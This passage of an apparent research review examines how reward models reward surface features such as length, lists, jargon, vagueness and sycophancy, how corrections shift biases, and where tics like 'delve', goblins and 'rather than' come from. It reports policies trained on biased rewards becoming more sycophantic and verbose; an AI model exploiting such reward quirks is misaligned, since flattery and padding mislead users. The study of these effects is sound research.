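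The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to contain more of one feature, then rewrite the result to contain less. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that both versions had traces of GPT-4o's rewriting. (The instruction printed in the paper for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing sycophancy, so it's unclear how they made the less structured versions.) They used 100 questions per feature, and three people judged each pair by majority vote. For vagueness, three of the researchers were the judges, because the questions were about research on language technology.

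They then gave the pairs to four reward models and three language models acting as judges. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7%. People had favoured detailed answers in the study by Hu and colleagues, but those answers contained more information. Here GPT-4o was told to lengthen the answer and change nothing else.

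The reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in only 20.9%. The two disagreed in more than half of all pairs, which is no better than the 49% expected if their choices were unrelated. They also disagreed in more than 50% of pairs testing vagueness, where the reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time.

Sycophancy is less simple. People chose the more agreeable version about half the time. Language models acting as judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, but the reward models chose it less often than people did. The reward models still disagreed with the human majority in 40.6% of pairs, so they often favored the agreeable version in different cases than people did.

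To find the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that reproduced these rates exactly would give a bonus of about 0.64 for structure and 0.18 for jargon.

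In a minimal pair, even the smaller bonus would be enough to win every time, because nothing else differs. A high win rate in such pairs therefore shows that a bonus exists but not that it is large. This matters for the claim by Bharadwaj and colleagues that reward models may amplify subtle patterns in their data. They base it on the average correlation between the presence of a feature and the choices made, which was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The gap shows that the models' choices follow these features more than people's do, but some of it could arise from a bonus no larger than the data justify.

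### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds training pairs that contradict the unwanted pattern. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature, sometimes with a few hundred ordinary pairs, were enough to change the reward models' choices. Scores on RewardBench stayed about the same.

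| Feature | Change in how often the reward models choose it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The retraining clearly helped with vagueness and jargon. For the other three features, the intervals include zero, so the method may have had no effect on agreement with people or made it slightly worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases in disagreement to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did before retraining. This is likely, because the feature always appears in an answer that had already been rejected. The reward model gets no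 examples where the feature is useful, so it learns that the feature is bad in general.

### Correcting one feature and feeding another

All of these corrections target a feature that someone has already noticed. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that such a correction can shift the problem to other features. Surface features tend to occur together, and many carry some information about quality. If a correction removes the bonus for one, training can still raise the reward through the others.

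The formula for the best policy shows how this might happen. Suppose a starting model writes long answers half the time, and 20% of its long answers and 60% of its short ones sound confident. The reward model adds 1 for a long answer and 0.5 for a confident one, and β is 0.5. The tuned model then writes long answers 83% of the time and confident ones 47% of the time. Removing the length bonus lowers the share of long answers to 40% and raises the share of confident ones to 64%, even though the confidence bonus is unchanged. If the starting model had sounded confident equally often in long and short answers, removing the length bonus would not have changed the share of confident answers.

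The outcome thus depends on the starting model as well as the reward model, and this is why the usual checks can miss it. Lamparth and colleagues describe a typical correction as

corrected reward = reward − g × feature

where g is the weight of the feature in the best linear fit to the reward on a fixed set of answers. On that set, the correction brings the feature's weight to exactly zero and leaves the weights of the other features alone, so a test on the same answers will always look like a success. But the policy goes on to write different answers, and in those the weights can be different.

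They classify corrections by how the policy's answers change. A correction is a success if the answers get better and no other unwanted feature shifts, and a contaminated success if the answers get better but another feature shifts too. It is a substitution if another feature shifts and the answers do not get better, and an overcorrection if the answers get worse without such a shift. They then construct four starting models for which the same reward model, correction and test set lead to these four different outcomes. No score based on the fixed test set can distinguish the four cases, even if it includes the true quality of every answer. Measuring quality and the other features in the policy's own answers, before and after the correction, is enough to distinguish them.

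The proof shows that such cases can exist but not how common they are. For evidence from an actual training run, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward and repeated each setting four times. Between no penalty and the highest one, the results changed as follows:

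- The average answer became shorter, from 204 to 170 tokens.
- The confidence that the model stated in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84.
- Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%.
- Stated confidence became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. The chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy on the open questions stayed at the level of the starting model, so the penalty caused the damage. It is less certain that it did so by redirecting training towards confidence. The rise in confidence is small compared with the loss of accuracy, and a model trained to be brief might leave out reasoning or detail it needs to get facts right.

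A length penalty could also favour sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In their own training run, however, a length penalty did not measurably favour sycophancy.

They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward models or preference tuning and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve measured an improvement in the policy's answers but did not track enough other features. The standard is demanding, and even a method that meets it is safe only for the features the researchers listed. The proposed measure also uses averages, so it can miss changes that leave the average the same.

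Zhang and colleagues had come across a similar case two years earlier. Another group had retrained FsfairX on data meant to correct several biases other than formatting. Afterwards, the model preferred bold text in 77.5% of the test pairs, down from 95.5%, but it preferred lists in 84%, up from 68.5%.

### Correcting several features at once

Correcting one feature can shift the problem, so another approach is to correct many features together. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) does this without retraining the reward model. Its method, CIRM, uses 500 examples to find neurons whose activity rises or falls with a surface feature. When the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM sets these neurons to their median values, so that they no longer differ between answers. It covers length, paragraph breaks, exclamation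 marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt, and it changes less than 2% of the neurons.

CIRM had little effect on the features. DPO with labels from one reward model, GRM, raised the average number of bold markers in Gemma 2 9B's answers from 14.8 to 21.2, compared with 20.1 when CIRM was used. CIRM hardly changed FsfairX's choices and slightly increased its preference for bold text. Correcting the reward model still raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-controlled win rate after DPO, from 37.5% to 41.9% for GRM and from 37.8% to 39.5% for FsfairX. A weaker preference for the five features can hardly explain the gain for FsfairX.

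Shinoda and colleagues also tested two corrections for length alone in the same experiments, which provides a partial check on substitution. With GRM, both corrections made the answers shorter but raised the average number of exclamation marks from 0.50 to 0.66 with one and 0.62 with the other. With FsfairX, exclamation marks did not increase, and bold text became less frequent in every case. Substitution therefore seems to depend on the reward model, and correcting for length can also reduce other features that tend to accompany it.

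Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, report larger effects. Their method changes only the last step of the reward model, which multiplies a list of internal numbers h by weights w to get the score. For each feature, they estimate the direction C in which h moves as the feature increases, and then reduce the part of w that lies along it:

new w = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

When λ is 1, moving along C no longer changes the score. The method sets λ separately for each feature and limits how much accuracy the reward model may lose. For a new data set, it selects the features that most affect the scores, without using the preference labels. Across five reward models, combining several corrections raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench-Hard and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, which both test resistance to superficial features.

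Liu and colleagues also trained policies with GRPO, using one of the reward models, and measured the effects. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, rated the answers.

| Policy | Reward model | Words | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | before training | 274 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
| | original | 331 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
| | corrected | 285 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 4.53 |
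| Llama 3.2 3B | before training | 301 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| | original | 318 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| | corrected | 291 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 4.01 |

Training with the original reward model made both policies more verbose and more sycophantic, whereas training with the corrected one reduced sycophancy below its starting level. This is some of the best evidence that reward models can make policies more sycophantic and that a correction can prevent it, though it comes from one reward model and one AI judge. The comparison does part of what Lamparth and colleagues ask for by measuring more than one feature in the policy's own answers. It does not cover confidence or factual accuracy, the two measures that got worse under their length penalty.

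### Whether readers want the lists

A reward model that favours lists may be right to do so if readers like them. The human comparisons support this for structure. People chose the structured version about as often as the reward models did (89.5%), and the two disagreed in only 12.6% of pairs, the lowest figure for any of the five features. Zhang and colleagues found that the answers people preferred in Arena votes were also more likely to contain lists and bold text. GPT-4 shared these preferences, usually more strongly, but it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not.

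These judgements have limits. Participants in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues spent only a few minutes judging answers to single-sentence questions. Arena votes compare whole answers, so an answer with a list may win only because a better model wrote it.

Even if people like lists on average, a reward model can give them too much weight relative to content. In an example from Shinoda and colleagues, FsfairX scored a well-formatted answer about autumn leaves slightly above a short, correct one, although the well-formatted answer included an invented "autumn hormone". In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 chose the more rigorous of two correct solutions to a trigonometry problem, but chose the other when parts of it were in bold.

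Liu and colleagues tested this more broadly with Arena votes in which people's choices went against what the style of the answers would predict. On average, their five reward models agreed with people on only 32.8% of these pairs. The correction raised this to 50.8%, about the same as random guessing.

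## Overused words: "delve" and "goblin"

Researchers could study length and formatting by editing the preference data, training a new model and seeing what changed. But the best-known overused words come from commercial chatbots whose training data are secret, so outside researchers have had to infer the causes from the chatbots' output and from open models that resemble them. OpenAI has published its own investigation of one word, "goblin".

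### How Juzek and Ward found the words

Scientific abstracts from 2023 and 2024 contain words such as "delve" and "intricate" far more often than earlier abstracts do. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) investigated which words had spread because of chatbots and why chatbots use them so often.

Researchers counted words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and found about 7,300 whose frequency had risen significantly between 2020 and 2024. They selected the 50 words with the steepest rises, leaving out those with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron". They then had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write a new abstract from each summary. GPT-3.5 used 21 of the 50 words significantly more often than the human authors had. These 21 "focal words" include four forms of "delve"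 and three of "underscore", because the method counts each form separately.

They later repeated the procedure with GPT-4o mini, a newer OpenAI model. The table gives uses per million words.

| Word | PubMed, all years | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.3 | 183 | 23 |
| intricate | 6.2 | 163 | 316 |
| underscores | 4.9 | 60 | 1,049 |
| emphasizing | 9.9 | 138 | 368 |
| boasts | 0.2 | 5.4 | 0.6 |

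GPT-3.5 used "delves" more than 500 times as often as PubMed abstracts did. GPT-4o mini used it much less, but used "underscores" 17 times as often as GPT-3.5 had. So the overused words can differ greatly between two models from the same company. Juzek and Ward say that OpenAI may have deliberately corrected the overuse, that its human raters may have reacted to it, or that flaws in the study's method may explain the change.

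### The causes they examined

A model might overuse a word because the word is just as common in its training data. OpenAI has not published those data, so Juzek and Ward checked preprint abstracts, news, Wikipedia and PubMed, which the data probably include. The focal words were far rarer in all of them than in GPT-3.5's abstracts. This is evidence against the pretraining data as the source, but it doesn't show how common the words were in the example answers used for SFT.

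Another theory is that models overuse "delve" because it is common in the English of countries such as Nigeria, where companies hire people to rate answers. A collection of texts from many varieties of English did not support this. But the collection has only about a million words for most varieties, and "delve" occurs one to four times per million words in larger collections, so a modest regional preference would be hard to detect.

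To examine the model's architecture, they compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version, which has also been through SFT and RLHF. They gave both models the human abstracts and GPT-3.5's versions and measured per-word entropy, which they treat as a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. The base model scored 1.616 on the human abstracts and 1.633 on GPT-3.5's. The chat model scored 1.051 and 0.886, so GPT-3.5's abstracts were easier to predict than human ones after tuning. Because the two models share an architecture, architecture alone can't explain that change.

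But this measure covers the whole text, and GPT-3.5's abstracts differ from human ones in more than 21 words. The effect was also weaker in later models. Tuning shifted the gap between the two kinds of abstract by 0.18 for Llama 2, but only by 0.07 for Llama 3 and 0.06 for Llama 3.1. Juzek and Ward list decoding settings such as temperature among the possible causes, but did not vary them in their experiments.

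To test the remaining explanation, human feedback, the researchers showed 201 people in India pairs of abstracts by GPT-3.5, one with at least three focal words and one with none. Overall, people slightly preferred the abstracts without focal words, though the difference was not significant. In half of the pairs, one abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, and people chose the other abstract about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the abstract with focal words about 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

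Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already knew "delve" as a sign of AI writing. If so, the experiment came too late to measure any preference that led GPT-3.5 to use the word, because that preference must have existed before the chatbot made "delve" notorious. Juzek and Ward also blame their method, since GPT-3.5 had to include words such as "surpasses" even where they didn't fit, which made those abstracts worse.

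### Choosing between texts with and without the words

A follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared the word use of a base model and its tuned version. Llama 3.2 3B and its Instruct version each continued the first halves of 9,853 abstracts, producing over two million words per model. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of these more often than the human authors did in the real second halves.

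"Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. A rate of 0.6 amounts to only one or two occurrences, so the 8,342% increase for "nuanced" is very imprecise. Still, the tuned model used the word about a hundred times, which is clearly more than chance would produce. "Radar" is also on the list. Several abstracts were about radar, and the tuned model stayed on topic while the base model did not. Some of the 814 words may therefore reflect better continuations rather than a preference for particular words.

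The tuned model therefore passes the second test (more of the feature than in the base model). To find out whether raters prefer such words, Juzek and Ward staged a labelling task of their own. The tuned Llama wrote 500 versions of an abstract for each of 50 topics, and each version got a score:

score = sum over all words of (percentage increase from base to tuned model / 1,000)

One "nuanced" adds 8.3 to the score, one "underscore" adds 2.8, and "of" adds almost nothing. The researchers removed every version containing any of the 21 focal words, so that participants would not recognise the words, and formed 30 pairs of similar length with a large difference in score. The average scores were 7.2 and 1.7, a gap smaller than the contribution of a single "nuanced". The 400 participants were from the Global South, where AI companies often recruit raters; 90% came from Africa and 10% from Southeast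 Asia. After excluding people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, the researchers had 4,039 choices, and participants chose the higher-scoring version 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward call this highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although they concern only 30 pairs and each participant made many of them. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between pairs and participants, gave the same 52.4%. Its z-value of 33.2 measures the distance from zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%, which would be chance. The z-value implies a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, and luck alone would produce a deviation that large about one time in eight.

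If the preference is real, a reward model that matched it would, by the Bradley-Terry formula, give a bonus of about 0.10 to the version with more of these words. With β at 0.1, the best policy would raise the odds of writing that version by a factor of 2.6. The tuned Llama used "underscore" about 29 times as often as the base model, which would require a β below 0.03. Individual words may have a larger bonus than the average, and repeated rounds of training can add to the effect, but the measured preference alone is too small to account for the overuse.

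"Nuanced" showed a similar pattern to "delve". When the higher-scoring version contained the word, people chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Perhaps people had learned to recognise this word too, but the researchers noticed the pattern only afterwards and say they need more data.

### Human feedback or example answers

Neither study used real preference data from a chatbot or ran the third test, which would be to edit such data and retrain a model on it. Llama's tuned version also differs from its base model in both SFT and DPO. Juzek and Ward set SFT aside because nobody had shown that it contributes to overused words.

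Newer evidence suggests that models can come to share a favourite word before any preference tuning. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to pick any word, up to eight times each, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The word is rare in ordinary text, ranking 113th in frequency among the 122 different answers. Parikh also tested open models whose developers had released versions from successive stages of tuning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced the largest single shift towards the answers that other models give, and "serendipity" first appeared at that stage. Later stages changed little. Picking a word on request is not the same as overusing it in an essay, however.

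*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on a rhetorical figure common in chatbot prose, says RLHF is probably the decisive source of such habits, but acknowledges that Juzek and Ward left the question open. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence up to October 2026, still describes the mechanism behind the focal words as unsettled.

### OpenAI's goblins

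OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI had access to its own rewards, training data and user traffic.

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI does not say how common the words were in absolute terms, and at the time it did not find the rise especially alarming.

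A larger increase with GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation. Many of the mentions came from users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles on offer in ChatGPT. Its system prompt told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to use playful language against pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each share of the mentions by the matching share of the responses gives

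Nerdy / all others = (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

On average, a Nerdy response thus contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as a response of any other kind. This doesn't yet show that training caused the difference, because the prompt encourages whimsy and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games.

OpenAI therefore looked at the rewards, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the data sets. OpenAI doesn't report how many data sets there were or how large the difference was. Answers that mention goblins are probably also more playful in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the word as the minimal pairs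 in the formatting studies do. The reward may have favoured the playfulness, which often came with goblins. Either way, the model gets more reward on average when it mentions goblins.

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt. Yet when OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The absolute increases could still differ greatly. For example, if Nerdy answers went from 78 mentions per thousand to 156, the others might go from one to two. A simple change in the model would produce this pattern. A language model computes a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. Adding 1 to a rare token's score in every context makes it about 2.7 times as likely, however rare it was to begin with. OpenAI does not report whether this happened, but it concludes that the habit spread from the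 Nerdy training to the rest of the model.

### How outputs became training data

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often in the answers it writes during training. Developers reuse some of these answers as SFT examples, and the next round of training strengthens the habit. The SFT loss doesn't depend on who wrote an example or which prompt produced it, so a word rewarded in one personality can become part of the model's ordinary style.

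When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training examples that contained the words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even when OpenAI excluded GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. The Nerdy prompt can't explain that increase, so it must have come from training.

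Employees also noticed the creatures when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI responded by adding an instruction to the system prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and barred the model from mentioning certain creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". This suppresses the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command for users who want to run Codex without the instruction.

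OpenAI's account covers more of the steps from reward to output than any outside study of a commercial chatbot could. But its data are unpublished, so nobody outside the company can check the percentages or see how many other rewards and words it looked at. OpenAI changed the reward and the data, as the third test requires, but gives no figures for a model trained afterwards. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest models from any company.

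### Planting goblins in small models

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how the habit of mentioning goblins spreads in open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They had a model write thousands of answers that all mentioned a goblin, then used those answers for supervised fine-tuning under different system prompts.

After training under one specific prompt, models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers with that prompt and in only 0.4% with others. If the models had first been trained on goblin answers without any system prompt, the same training led to rates of 72.8% with the specific prompt and 68.0% with others. The first stage alone raised the rate under other prompts to 46.4%, so the second stage added about 22 percentage points there, though it added almost nothing on its own.

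This fits OpenAI's account of the loop, in which later training on a personality can spread goblins much further once they have entered the general training data. The match is loose because every training answer here contained a goblin and the models learned by imitation, while OpenAI's models learned from a reward and from data in which presumably only a small minority of examples mentioned goblins.

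Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to limit mentions of goblins to the system prompt used in training. They added a KL penalty that kept the model's answers without a system prompt close to those it gave before training. When they trained the smaller model under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" without the penalty, goblins appeared in 56.0% of answers with that prompt and 39.4% of answers with other prompts. With the penalty, the figures were 61.0% and 4.5%.

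### What grows when a model trains on its own text

In OpenAI's loop, a reward shapes the outputs that return as training data. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, Liu (2026) ran a loop with no reward. A fair sample of a model's output matches the frequencies the model already produces, apart from chance, so one might expect this loop to change little.

Decoding settings upset this balance. Suppose a model chooses one of two words 70% of the time and the other 30%, and developers sample from it at a temperature of 0.9, which slightly favours the more likely word. If the model is then trained on those samples and learns their word frequencies exactly, the first word's share reaches 92% after ten rounds of sampling and training.

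Liu used five small base models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Pythia with 2.8 billion. Each wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and trained on them for one epoch, and the new version then wrote the next 3,000. This went on for ten rounds, with no human text added. Liu had chosen 17 features in advance. For GPT-2, some of them changed as follows:

| Feature | Change in frequency |
|---|---|
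| Connectives ("however", "moreover") | +126% |
| Hedges ("perhaps", "possibly") | +44% |
| Em dashes | +29% |
| Sentences starting with "And", "But" or "So" | +19% |
| Relative clauses | −28% |
| Subjunctives | −53% |
| Passives | −56% |
| Parentheses | −57% |
| Question marks | −92% |
| Exclamation marks | −99% |

By the usual measures, the text seemed to become more sophisticated, with longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Liu argues that features vanish faster when they need more nested grammatical relations, which range from none for a connective to three for a subjunctive. Across all five models, the number of nested relations had a correlation of 0.54 with the rate of decline, compared with only 0.23 for a feature's initial frequency. In GPT-2 alone, the correlation with nested relations was 0.37 and not significant.

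Surface markers grew more consistently than constructions declined. In the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, connectives roughly doubled and hedges nearly quadrupled. Passives fell by half, but question marks rose by 44% and parentheses by 723%. Exclamation marks contradict the theory, since they need no grammar but still almost disappeared from GPT-2's text. Liu argues that they were too rare at the start, at 1.03 per thousand tokens, to benefit from the loop, but hedges grew from a starting rate of only 1.16.

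As a control, Liu trained GPT-2 in the same way on fresh human text. Depth was then unrelated to the changes, and the fastest change was 0.046 per generation on a logarithmic scale. Over ten generations, that adds up to a rise of about 58% or a fall of about 37%, which is larger than the growth in em dashes or hedges but much smaller than the rise in connectives or the loss of question marks. The loss of question marks may partly come from the prompts, which all began plain statements and led the models towards essays.

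The growth of connectives, hedges and dashes also depended on the decoding settings. Liu's main experiment used a temperature of 0.9, excluded unlikely tokens and penalised repetition. In shorter runs of five generations with GPT-2, a more restrictive setting made nearly every feature decline, including the surface markers. Sampling from the model's full probability distribution reduced surface markers by about 11% on average, and features at the same depth as passives and questions by 26.5%. When developers reuse a model's outputs, the sampling settings can therefore determine whether the connectives it uses most become more or less common.

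## The construction "rather than" in machine-written papers

Fine-tuned models can overuse sentence patterns as well as words. One such pattern is antithesis, rejecting one thing to assert another, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) measured how far "rather than" has spread in natural language processing papers and asked whether preference tuning is the cause.

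### How common the phrase has become

"Rather than" occurred 0.134 times per 1,000 words in 4,744 papers published in 2019 by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). It occurred 0.993 times per 1,000 words, about seven times as often, in 1,821 papers in the ACL's format that appeared online between January and September 2026. Not every kind of contrast became more common, since "instead of" fell from 0.165 to 0.105. The form "X, not Y" rose from 0.049 to 0.201. The true increase was probably closer to tenfold, because only 38% of the search matches from 2019 were real examples of the form, compared with 94% of those from 2026.

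Nobody knows how much of the 2026 papers was written by language models. The researchers therefore had three OpenAI models write papers from the titles and abstracts of 400 real papers, half from each year. GPT-4o reviewed each draft, and the model that wrote the draft then revised it. None of the prompts contained "rather than". The table shows how often the phrase appeared per 1,000 words.

| Writer | 2019 titles, first draft | 2019 titles, revised | 2026 titles, first draft | 2026 titles, revised |
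|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.11 | – | 1.06 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 1.98 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 1.84 | 2.24 | 1.89 |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, used the phrase no more often than papers from 2019 did. The two newer OpenAI models used it in every paper, even when they worked from 2019 titles, so a change in research topics can't explain their high rates. Three Claude models had the same habit. Working from a quarter of the same sources, they used the phrase 0.72 to 0.89 times per 1,000 words for 2019 titles and 1.03 to 1.19 times for 2026 titles.

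When GPT-6 Sol revised its drafts, "rather than" became less common, but "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77 for 2019 titles and from 1.42 to 1.94 for 2026 titles. This looks like one surface feature replacing another, as can happen after a reward model is corrected. For Claude, at least, the substitution seems less direct. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped "rather than" from 92 sentences when revising, and another antithesis replaced it in only 21 of them. Most of its additional "X, not Y" constructions were in new sentences.

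### When the phrase bothers readers

"Rather than" is ordinary English, so a high rate alone does not show that anything is wrong. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses from real papers as annoying or legitimate without seeing which year each came from. One found 11.5% of the 2026 uses and 1.6% of the 2019 uses annoying, and the other found 8.3% and none. They seldom agreed on which uses were annoying. Of the 652 uses from 2026, 116 annoyed at least one of them but only 13 annoyed both. They had also expected the newer papers to annoy them more, which may have made them more alert to the phrase in general.

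The annoyance adds up over a paper. If each use annoys a reader with probability p, independently of the others, a paper with k uses contains at least one annoying use with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The median 2026 paper contains "rather than" six times, which gives a 52% chance that at least one use would annoy the first reader. Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that 51% of all 2026 papers contain a use that would annoy the first reader, and 42% contain one that would annoy the second.

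Both readers were especially likely to object to disavowals, in which authors decline a stronger claim about their own work. In a separate set that mixed real and generated papers, the first reader found 52% of disavowals and 9% of other uses annoying, while the second found 21% and 5% annoying. Disavowals made up 28% of GPT-5.6 Sol's uses in this set, 11% of uses in real 2026 papers and none of the uses in 2019 papers.

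### Three tests of where it comes from

The researchers had no access to the data that OpenAI and Anthropic use for preference tuning, so they began with four public data sets. For each pair of answers, they recorded whether each answer contained the phrase, then estimated how the phrase changed an answer's odds of being preferred, with length held fixed. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 1.37 raises a 50% chance of being preferred to 58%.

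| Data set | Judge | Pairs | "rather than" | "not only … but" | "X, not Y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61,000 | 0.99 | 1.39 | 1.24 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | GPT-4o | 270,000 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| HelpSteer2 | people | 7,000 | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.14 |
| HelpSteer3 | people | 22,000 | 1.24 | 1.13 | 1.35 |

People favoured answers with "rather than" more strongly than the language models did. These preferences are modest, but training could greatly amplify them. A ratio of 1.37 would multiply the odds that an answer contains the phrase by 23, according to the formula for the best policy with β at 0.1. However, the comparison controls only for length. Answers with "rather than" may also be more precise, and the judges may have favoured them for that reason.

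The second test used minimal pairs to isolate the phrase. The researchers took 424 sentences from real papers and made two more versions of each, one without the "rather than" clause and one with a non-contrasting clause of the same length in its place. Four open reward models scored all the versions. On average, they scored the original 0.83 to 2.46 points above the shortened version. The replacement clause accounted for 54% to 70% of that gain, so a large part of the preference was for longer text. The original still scored 0.26 to 1.13 points above the version with the replacement clause.

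That remaining lead may not come from the contrast itself, because Claude Opus 5.5 wrote only one replacement for each sentence, and some replacements may have been less informative than the originals. For the 90 sentences from 2019, only two of the four reward models clearly preferred the original to the replacement. All four models belong to one family, but a study of Mandarin suggests that the preference is not limited to that family. *Not X, but When* (2026) reports that three of five reward models favoured sentences of the form "not X, but Y" over versions that reversed the order or kept only Y, even where the correction was optional.

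For the third test, Zamaraeva and colleagues used 256,000 answers that models from 2023 had written for UltraFeedback. The system prompt for each answer contained a randomly chosen principle, such as helpfulness or honesty, so a difference in wording between principles is an effect of the instruction. Compared with an instruction to be helpful, an instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%, and lowered the odds of "not only … but" by 32%. These results show how models respond to a prompt, and training a model to be honest might have a different effect.

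### What a judgement of two answers can miss

Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the habit is a side effect of preference tuning. Developers want models that are honest and don't overstate what they know, and a model can easily give that impression by naming a stronger claim and then declining to make it. A judge comparing two short answers may see the phrase once and take it as a sign of care. The phrase becomes a problem only when it recurs throughout a long text or a whole literature, which the judge never sees.

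This difference could be large. Suppose a model uses "rather than" twice per 1,000 words and one use in ten annoys the reader. About 5% of 250-word answers would then contain an annoying use, compared with 72% of 6,000-word papers.

The preference data do not test this part of the conjecture, because the researchers recorded whether an answer contained the phrase but not how often. If the conjecture is right, the advantage of "rather than" should shrink or reverse in long answers that repeat it. One result also fits the conjecture poorly. If models use the phrase to appear careful, an instruction to state a level of confidence should encourage it, but that instruction lowered the odds of "rather than" by 15%. Perhaps an explicit statement of confidence makes the phrase unnecessary.

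### The Tülu 3 checkpoints

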